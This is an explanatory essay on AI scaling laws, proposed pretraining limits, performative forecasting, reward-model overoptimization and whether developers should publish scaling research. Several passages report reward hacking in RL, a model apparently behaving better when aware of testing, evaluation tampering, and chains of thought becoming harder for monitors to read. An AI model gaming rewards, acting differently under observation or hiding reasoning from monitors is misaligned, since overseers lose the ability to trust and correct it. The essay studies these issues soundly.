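Kaplan also warned that developers could easily raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add training goals besides predicting the next token. It could also train a diffusion model like Duo, which did slightly better than a standard model on school mathematics even though it needs far more compute to reach the same loss.

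Manipulating the loss would cost a developer little, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about what the product can do, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward RL. They could start from a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much more on tasks, or even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. According to Lorica, Anthropic also raised the risk that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

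Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks. If a task's reward is badly designed, heavy training can teach a model to pursue reward instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan linked some recent alignment incidents to such tasks. He also thinks that more capable base models learn more general lessons from alignment training. As evidence, he cited an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time, in which a lower score means less misaligned behavior.

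| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim. Larger base models scored better after similar training, but a loss limit would lead developers to give small base models much more RL, and the audit did not measure the effect of that extra RL.

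A stronger base model is also harder to monitor for safety. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledged the problem and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when told to. He argued that monitors can improve along with the models they watch. Better monitors may catch particular misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, but they still can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

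In place of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with several other measures:

- a capability score such as the ECI, measured after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting such evaluators in. Developers would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had announced days earlier that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

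### Which measure should set the limit?

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about which measure should determine when a developer has to stop. Their proposals are more similar than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not quite propose. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture gains from RL, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

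Kaplan has the better evidence on reinforcement learning. Any agreement that ignored reinforcement learning would leave developers free to make gains as large as o3's, and o3 was an early reasoning model.

Pachocki has the better argument about timing. A developer can forecast the loss before training and measure it before RL begins, but can get a final capability score only after the model is finished. By then, its researchers may already be using the model to develop the next one. Kaplan's waiting period would help only if it is long enough for evaluators to do their work.

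A capability score also depends on good tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An index of existing tests cannot cover the unknown abilities that Pachocki expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Scores also vary with how a model is run. Anthropic compared Claude models at their best internal settings with OpenAI models at public settings.

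Loss seems more useful as a trigger for extra checks than as a hard limit. A developer whose model reached an agreed loss would admit evaluators and test for dangerous abilities before going further, but would not necessarily have to stop. It would have less reason to manipulate the loss, because the consequences of reaching that level would be milder. But a trigger slows development only if a bad result forces the developer to wait, so companies would still have to agree on what counts as a bad result. Developers would also need a separate limit for RL, perhaps based on capability scores.

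### What competitors learned

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the figures couldn't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. Anthropic had been more cautious a month earlier, when it redacted evidence it thought "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

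Microsoft can now estimate how far it is behind OpenAI. MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased model. At the pace METR measured for 2026, the first gap equals about four and a half months of OpenAI's progress and the second about six and a half. A company without access to OpenAI's code can't make this estimate, but it can see that pretraining is improving quickly again at two leading developers.

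Anthropic's curve also shows how much stronger its internal models are than its products. Its November model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, while Fable 5.2, the best model it had released, scored 179.4.

The curves are much less useful for planning a training run than the studies of 2020 and 2022. OpenAI plotted loss against release dates rather than compute, so a competitor can't fit a scaling law to the chart or work out how large a model to build. Neither company published the number of parameters, the amount of text or the training methods behind each point. Kaplan's statement that frontier models can take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train may be more useful to a smaller developer, because it suggests that better methods could make up for a shortage of chips.

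Pachocki's list of abilities gives competitors another reason to invest. A company that has not yet reached a loss of 0.76 now knows that OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematics at about that level, and that OpenAI expects more at 0.70. He published the figures to persuade developers to agree on a limit, but a research team could use them to ask for a larger pretraining budget.

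## Can any science that predicts AI progress avoid guiding it?

A science that predicts AI progress from things developers control can't avoid guiding them. Anyone who knows how the loss depends on model size, data and compute also knows how to lower it. Forecasts that only extend a trend over time guide developers much less, though people can still adopt them as targets. They are also less useful to a government that wants to slow development, because it too needs to know which inputs matter.

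### From a cause to an instruction

The argument goes back at least to 1620, when the English philosopher Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*. In the third aphorism of its first book, he wrote that human knowledge and human power coincide, because people who don't know a cause can't produce its effect. He added that a cause in theory serves as a rule in practice.

The philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause in *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes this connection explicit. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without affecting Y by any other route, would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather.

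Researchers find scaling laws by making the kind of changes Woodward describes. They vary a model's size and training data and record the resulting loss. With Epoch AI's constants, DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats for a run that divides Gopher's compute well between model size and training data, and about 1.92 for one with ten times the compute. A developer who wants a loss of 1.92 can use this forecast as a guide and train with ten times Gopher's compute.

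Some accurate predictions are harder to turn into plans for building better models. Ruan and colleagues used models' general scores on standard tests to predict when they would learn to unscramble words. A developer could raise those scores by training a model on the test questions, but the model wouldn't gain the abilities that usually come with higher scores.

Knowing what causes progress, even correctly, guides only those who can act on it. People can use a forecast as a recipe when they control the inputs, want the result, and can learn the method more easily from the forecast than by trial and error.

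Most people can use DeepMind's formula only to understand how models learn, because few control the inputs to a very large training run. A company with a large supply of chips can also use it to plan, and a government that is able to limit training runs can use it as a guide. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that any proposal that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labor, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very fast progress driven by AI itself) by a year. Such an estimate requires some view of how progress depends on compute.

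Scaling laws are especially useful for planning training runs because trial and error is expensive at full scale. If Meta could have cheaply trained dozens of full-scale versions of Llama 3 in different sizes, it would have found the best size by comparing them, and a scaling law would have saved it little.

A forecast can guide people even when it is wrong. OpenAI's 2020 rule gave developers a simple way to improve their models using inputs they controlled, and it led them to build models too large for their compute budgets.

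### Forecasts that change expectations

A forecast can also influence events without giving anyone a method, because people act on what they expect. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's law.

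From the early 1990s, the US semiconductor industry turned the trend into a schedule. It published roadmaps, later with companies from other countries, that set out how small chip parts would need to be in each future year and which manufacturing problems had no known solution. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at about the same time, so a shared schedule reduces the risk that a supplier develops its part before the others are ready. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule also has a strong reason to keep up. It is hard to say how much the roadmaps sped up progress, because there was no similar industry without one for comparison.

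In economics, people's use of one model changed the prices it described. The Black-Scholes-Merton model of 1973 gives a theoretical price for an option, the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied how traders in Chicago used it. Some carried printed sheets of its prices onto the trading floor, and market prices moved closer to the model's. After the stock market crash of 1987, they moved further away again.

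*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls this the standard demonstration that a model can make itself true. It also describes three kinds of influence that MacKenzie later distinguished:

- In generic performativity, people use a model.
- In effective performativity, using the model changes what they do.
- In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world more like it.

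Developers have changed their plans because of scaling laws, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But believing a scaling law does not make it more accurate, because the loss of a model with a given size, design and training set doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Chinchilla beat Gopher despite developers' confidence in the 2020 rule.

Expectations can affect when a developer reaches a given loss, because the timing depends on investment. Altman's 2025 remark that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon could help keep that investment growing, whereas believing DeepMind's formula could not make it more accurate.

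In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form, which they called performative prediction. A simple invented example shows how it works. Suppose that AI would improve by 10 percent a year on some measure if nobody made a forecast, and that investors respond to a forecast of f percent by adding half of f to the rate. Actual progress is then

10 + 0.5f

If forecasters predict 10 percent progress, actual progress is 15 percent. If they correct the forecast to 15, progress rises to 17.5. Repeated corrections bring both numbers toward 20, where the forecast is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. In this example, it has caused half of the progress it predicts, yet its record looks as good as that of an accurate forecast with no influence. A forecast of 40 percent would be wrong, but it would still raise progress to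 30.

A good forecasting record can't show that the forecasts merely describe events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that both shape outcomes and match them. It also shows that such predictions can still be as inaccurate as possible case by case. Suppose a forecaster gives every research project a 50 percent chance of success, and funders respond by picking half of the projects at random and making sure that only those succeed. The forecast is right on average but contains no information about which projects will succeed.

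*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention. It focuses on cases where people react only to the published prediction, not to the method behind it. Moore's forecast was roughly such a case, since a chipmaker could aim for 65,000 components without knowing how Moore had arrived at the number. But a developer choosing a model's size needs the formula, or at least the recommended number of tokens per parameter, not just the predicted loss.

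### Forecasts by date

METR's time-horizon forecasts come closer than scaling laws to prediction without instruction. METR gives AI models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If H₀ is the horizon at the start, the horizon after t months is

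H = H₀ × 2^(t/7)

At that rate, a horizon of one hour grows to eight hours in 21 months and to a working month of 167 hours in about four years and four months.

The only variable in this formula is time, which developers can't control, so they can't use it to decide whether to buy more chips, collect better text or do more reinforcement learning. The trend still depends on all of these, because it continues only if developers keep increasing their inputs and improving their methods at something like the past pace. If budgets stopped growing, no one could use the formula to calculate how much the trend would slow.

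The forecast can still become a target. A company can try to double its models' horizon in less than seven months, and investors can conclude that a company below the trend is falling behind. To hit the target, the company has to get its method from elsewhere, such as a scaling law.

A recent dispute shows the limits of measuring AI progress without identifying its causes. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, discusses METR's study of Anthropic. METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some people in AI safety took this as alarming evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Skeptics criticized the study's rigor, which Anthropic's heavy redactions had weakened, or noted that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

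A government would need to know which explanation is right before choosing a response. A rule that delays the use of new models for research could slow progress if AI's own research work causes most of the acceleration, but it would do much less if extra compute is the main cause. A government can learn from METR's measurement that it has less time to prepare, but it would need knowledge about inputs to tell which explanation is right, and developers could use that knowledge too.

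### A law about a harm

A law about something developers want less of may help with more than safety. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a harm that arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, too much of this training makes the answers worse. For example, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better may keep favoring length after it has stopped helping.

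Measuring the damage with human judges would have been expensive, so the researchers, all at OpenAI, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model's answers to score higher on a small reward model, and scored those answers with the gold model too. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

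They improved the answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues described the gold score, R, with these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly the damage grows. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows much more slowly than n.

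The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where its derivative is zero. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 for both reward models. The scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, and the language model starts with a score of zero.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score, weaker reward model (β = 0.3) | Gold score, stronger reward model (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
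| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

With the weaker reward model, the best number of answers is about 43, and using 60,000 loses most of the gain. With the stronger one, the best number is about 1,400, and going far beyond it loses little of the gain.

In the experiments, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the highest gold score that a reward model of a given size would allow. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked when they tested it on up to 60,000.

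This law helps a developer build a better product by showing when to stop training and how much a larger reward model would help. In the experiments, a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make the damage worse, although the larger model had less to gain from the training.

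Gao and colleagues also derived advice on collecting new human feedback during training. Suppose a developer splits the training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up, the final score rises by

β × d × ln k

With one round of reinforcement learning, the score peaks at β × d. Four rounds covering the same total distance would therefore gain 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times as much. The researchers had not tested these assumptions and expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

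Later work has extended the law in ways that builders can use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4 as the judge, it found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the result is better evidence for a rise and fall than for one exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) focuses on how overoptimization limits the performance a developer can achieve. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for it. Such a law would help developers decide how much feedback to buy.

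A scaling law that predicts a harm can guide developers just as one that predicts loss does, at least when the harm damages the product. That guidance is mostly welcome, because the developer and its customers both want answers that people really prefer. If a harm falls mainly on outsiders, as when a model helps someone commit a crime, the developer has less commercial reason to use the scaling law, and a government might have to require it to.

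Gao and colleagues also warned that the law may break down in the most serious version of the problem, when models can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The models in their study were too weak to do this.

### Drawing a line around capabilities work

Even if useful predictions nearly always help someone build AI, safety researchers could still try to favor work that helps safety more than capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers improve the balance between the two, so that a gain in safety does not come with an equal or larger gain in general ability. People in AI safety call such side effects capabilities externalities. The paper includes a worksheet for researchers to analyze how their own projects affect catastrophic risks.

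*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, offers a statistical test that compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both general capabilities and training compute. If a benchmark's correlation with general capabilities were 0.9, for instance, those capabilities would account for 81 percent of the variation in its scores, and a developer could expect to raise the safety score just by training a larger model. The researchers define safetywashing as presenting improvements in capabilities as progress in safety. They propose defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities.

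By that standard, lowering the loss is clearly not a safety goal. Overoptimization is harder to classify because larger reward models are less prone to it, so a developer can reduce it partly by scaling up, but also by stopping training earlier or collecting fresh feedback. The test classifies research goals but is little help in judging how a finding will be used. A developer can plan a larger model with the same scaling curve that a researcher studied to forecast danger.

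In November 2026, proposals to slow AI development made the question more practical. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They need a definition of capabilities activities that meets three requirements. Restricting these activities should slow progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape the definition by relabeling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

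Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. They admit the boundaries are fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. They consider activities that use very little compute negligible.

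A scaling experiment that helps a developer plan a larger model seems to count as capabilities research under these principles, even if its researchers were interested in safety. But many scaling experiments use so little compute that how they are classified would hardly affect a company's total.

One weakness of using compute to measure research is that a small experiment can support a conclusion that makes every later large run more efficient. The two runs in which Hoffmann and colleagues tested the 2020 allocation rule directly against their own took only about 0.3 percent of Gopher's compute, though the whole DeepMind study took more. A cap on research compute would not prevent such a discovery, but it would reduce what a company could do with it.

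Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute more broadly, as any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. One of their main examples is experiments to improve algorithms and data. The small runs that developers use to choose a model's size or training text would therefore count, and the experiments of Gao and colleagues probably would too. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a company that agrees to slow down, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent.

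They concede that they can't give a precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use compute outside the capabilities category in ways that greatly improve capabilities. Scaling research makes that condition hard to meet, because an auditor would have to judge how much a small experiment might later improve capabilities.

Anthropic already applies such a line to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. A study like Gao and colleagues' could reasonably be classified either way, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to call it safety work.

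Because the line is hard to draw, it may be better to ask whether a piece of research reduces risk on balance. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that help people develop advanced AI safely: progress in safety methods, the ability to track and forecast risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Scaling research could reduce risk by improving forecasts and helping governments choose limits, but it also helps developers, which could increase risk by leaving less time for safety methods to catch up.

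Developers have probably gained more than governments from the scaling laws published so far, because forecasts of the loss were more useful to them and they were ready to act much sooner. OpenAI described GPT-3 four months after its 2020 scaling study, but the first US rule based on training compute, a presidential order that required companies to report very large runs, came in October 2023. A government that already had the power to limit training runs could use a new scaling law almost as soon as developers did.

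## What happens when developers withhold what they know about scaling?

When a developer withholds a scaling law, competitors with enough money and chips can soon work it out themselves, because the experiments are small and the method is public. Secrecy is better at protecting training text, detailed methods and finished models. It also stops governments and outside scientists, who usually can't repeat the work, from checking what a company says about its own progress.

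### From open papers to closed ones

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, though it described the model's size and design. The scaling papers that followed were very open. Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas with all the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues added a table of model sizes and token counts that any competitor could copy.

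In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data, compute and methods out of its technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2.

| Model | Developer and year | Size published? | Training tokens published? | Scaling law published? |
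|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with constants |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with constants |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | No | No | Only the form of the equation |
| PaLM 2 | Google, 2023 | No | No | Best model sizes for small budgets |
| Llama 3 | Meta, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with constants |

OpenAI and Google kept the details of their products secret but still told competitors that the method worked. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller runs. Google reported that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which confirmed DeepMind's rule.

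### Did secrecy work?

GPT-4's size and the amount of its training data seem to have leaked within four months of its release. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, used about 280 billion of them for each token and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations if those numbers are right. OpenAI never confirmed them.

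Other groups soon fitted their own scaling laws, including DeepSeek in January 2024 and Meta that July. Fitting a law costs very little compared with the training run it helps to plan. The open project Marin fitted its law to 81 models, each trained with at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so together they took less than 2.5 × 10²². That much computing would cost less than $200,000 at the chip speed and price in Farhadi and Pratt's lecture, with as much idle time as in the Llama run they describe. Llama 3's largest training run took more than 1,500 times as much compute as the 81 models combined. Salaries and failed experiments add to the cost of a law, but any company that can afford a training run of that size can also afford the runs needed to fit one.

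OpenAI was more secretive about reinforcement learning, and competitors caught up quickly there too. When it announced o1, it hid the model's full chain of thought from users and left the numbers off the compute axis of its performance chart. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model two months later and published the method behind R1 in January 2025. OpenAI then said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so independent discovery may not fully explain DeepSeek's speed. Still, anyone who saw the chart could learn the most important fact, that more RL compute would pay off.

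Training text is easier to protect because nobody can reconstruct a text collection from a fitted scaling curve. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better text brought larger gains between 2019 and 2025 than better model recipes did.

If a developer keeps a scaling law secret, outside researchers can't check it, and its mistakes may go uncorrected. DeepMind's researchers could correct the 2020 rule because OpenAI had published it, and Epoch AI found the errors in DeepMind's formula by working from the published paper.

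### The argument for withholding

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted one of the strictest policies. It would keep results inside the organisation unless its researchers saw a specific safety benefit in releasing them. MIRI explained its decision to share less in *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018), and *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that non-disclosure became the default for its research overall.

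MIRI was working on deconfusion, its term for learning to think clearly about how intelligent systems work. Its leaders worried that this understanding could help others build powerful AI sooner. They also thought researchers would explore ideas more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether a result would be safe to publish.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spreads. Scaling laws fit this description if faster AI development is dangerous. They are short, easy to copy, useful to anyone with enough chips, and impossible to take back once published. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. That year Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, suggested that AI researchers might have to stop publishing openly.

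But withholding a result only delays its spread until someone else finds it. Baidu's researchers had published power laws for language a year before MIRI announced its policy, and MIRI's silence could not affect what larger laboratories published. If only the most cautious groups keep quiet, they give up influence over the field without slowing it much. *miri 2024 mission and strategy update* later announced that MIRI had moved its main effort to policy and public outreach, which depends on evidence that outsiders can see.

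Developers who can see that a rival is close may cut corners on safety, so revealing who is ahead carries a different risk from revealing methods. Game theorists who model such races find that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead nearly decides who wins. When a small lead matters less, secrecy is either more dangerous or makes no difference.

### The argument for sharing

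Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the organisation whose evaluation team later became METR. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that publishing what current models can and cannot do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment. His reason was that people who underestimate the models will prepare too late.

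Christiano also thought speeding up work on AI agents was neutral or even good for safety. An agent that breaks a task into steps written in plain language is easier to oversee than a system trained only to produce results. If nobody builds such agents now, someone will build them later around stronger models, and abilities will jump more suddenly.

A reader who replied to Christiano accepted that sharing was probably good overall but disputed the point about agents. The reader expected developers to train models directly on complicated tasks with reinforcement learning, instead of relying on readable steps. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, and American companies now devote more than half of their computing resources to related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Christiano was also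 partly right, because today's reasoning models write out steps that monitors can read, although those steps are becoming harder to read.

Christiano wanted to share test tasks, results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He did not list scaling laws or training methods, so his argument is a stronger case for publishing how capable models are than for publishing how to train them.

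Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader case in September 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, for three reasons:

- Companies need details of one another's safety methods before they can agree on standards.
- Outside scientists bring different incentives, because an AI catastrophe would harm them but they gain less from going faster.
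- Readers can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one only if they can see the evidence.

Part of Cotra's first reason also supports withholding. She observes that companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Competitors can also use those publications to learn how to build stronger models. She accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out to protect companies' intellectual property.

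### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows how much a company may want to leave out. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and examined internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models. They wanted to know whether progress was speeding up and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI helping with research.

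| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though they were very unsure of the figure and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. They saw no convincing sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about this several times during the study.

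Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the chips to run them.

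METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

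METR complained that the public now has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Readers can see from the published scores that progress probably sped up, but they can't check why. Withholding the evidence matters more because much of it was ambiguous. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made the study harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That would increase the risks METR was worried about.

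McCandlish co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, which encouraged other developers to build larger models. Estimates of which methods are improving fastest could similarly show competitors where to put their researchers and chips.

His defense is weaker when the information would reveal a company's speed but not its methods. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Knowing that the number was close to two would hardly help a competitor train a better model. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),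 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, so the public had good reason to want the fuller account.

McCandlish also described the information as commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which redactions guard against faster AI development and which protect the company's lead.

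According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The review drew only on the company's internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Under an agreement announced in October, a separate METR team inside Anthropic can publish without prior approval. The remaining grounds for redaction include customer data and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

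Anthropic could also show the full study to officials without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Officials could then look into the causes of the acceleration without giving competitors the same details, as long as nobody leaked them. Outside scientists still could not check the work.

### How much do followers gain?

McCandlish's argument depends on how much competitors would gain from the details, and estimates for Chinese developers give a rough idea. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American developers and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, a difference of about 7 months.

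The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones. From this gap, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American developers are about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

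Besides using distillation, Chinese developers can copy efficiency gains that American developers have already proved, buy the same training data and RL tasks for less a few months later, read about new techniques, hear about them from other researchers, or benefit from stolen secrets and models. ChinaTalk, which lists these channels, gives no separate figure for published research. If distillation is worth 6.5 of the 7 months, everything else adds only a few weeks. The estimates are too rough to rely on that subtraction, and according to the newsletter, the other channels probably add more. Even so, newly published scaling laws probably account for very little of what followers gain today.

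Every serious developer already has the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022. DeepMind's 2022 correction would have improved the large models built before it by about as much as six months to a year of progress. A company that made an equally large discovery now could slow its followers by months if it kept the discovery secret and they didn't make it themselves. It would gain almost nothing by withholding another fit of a known formula.

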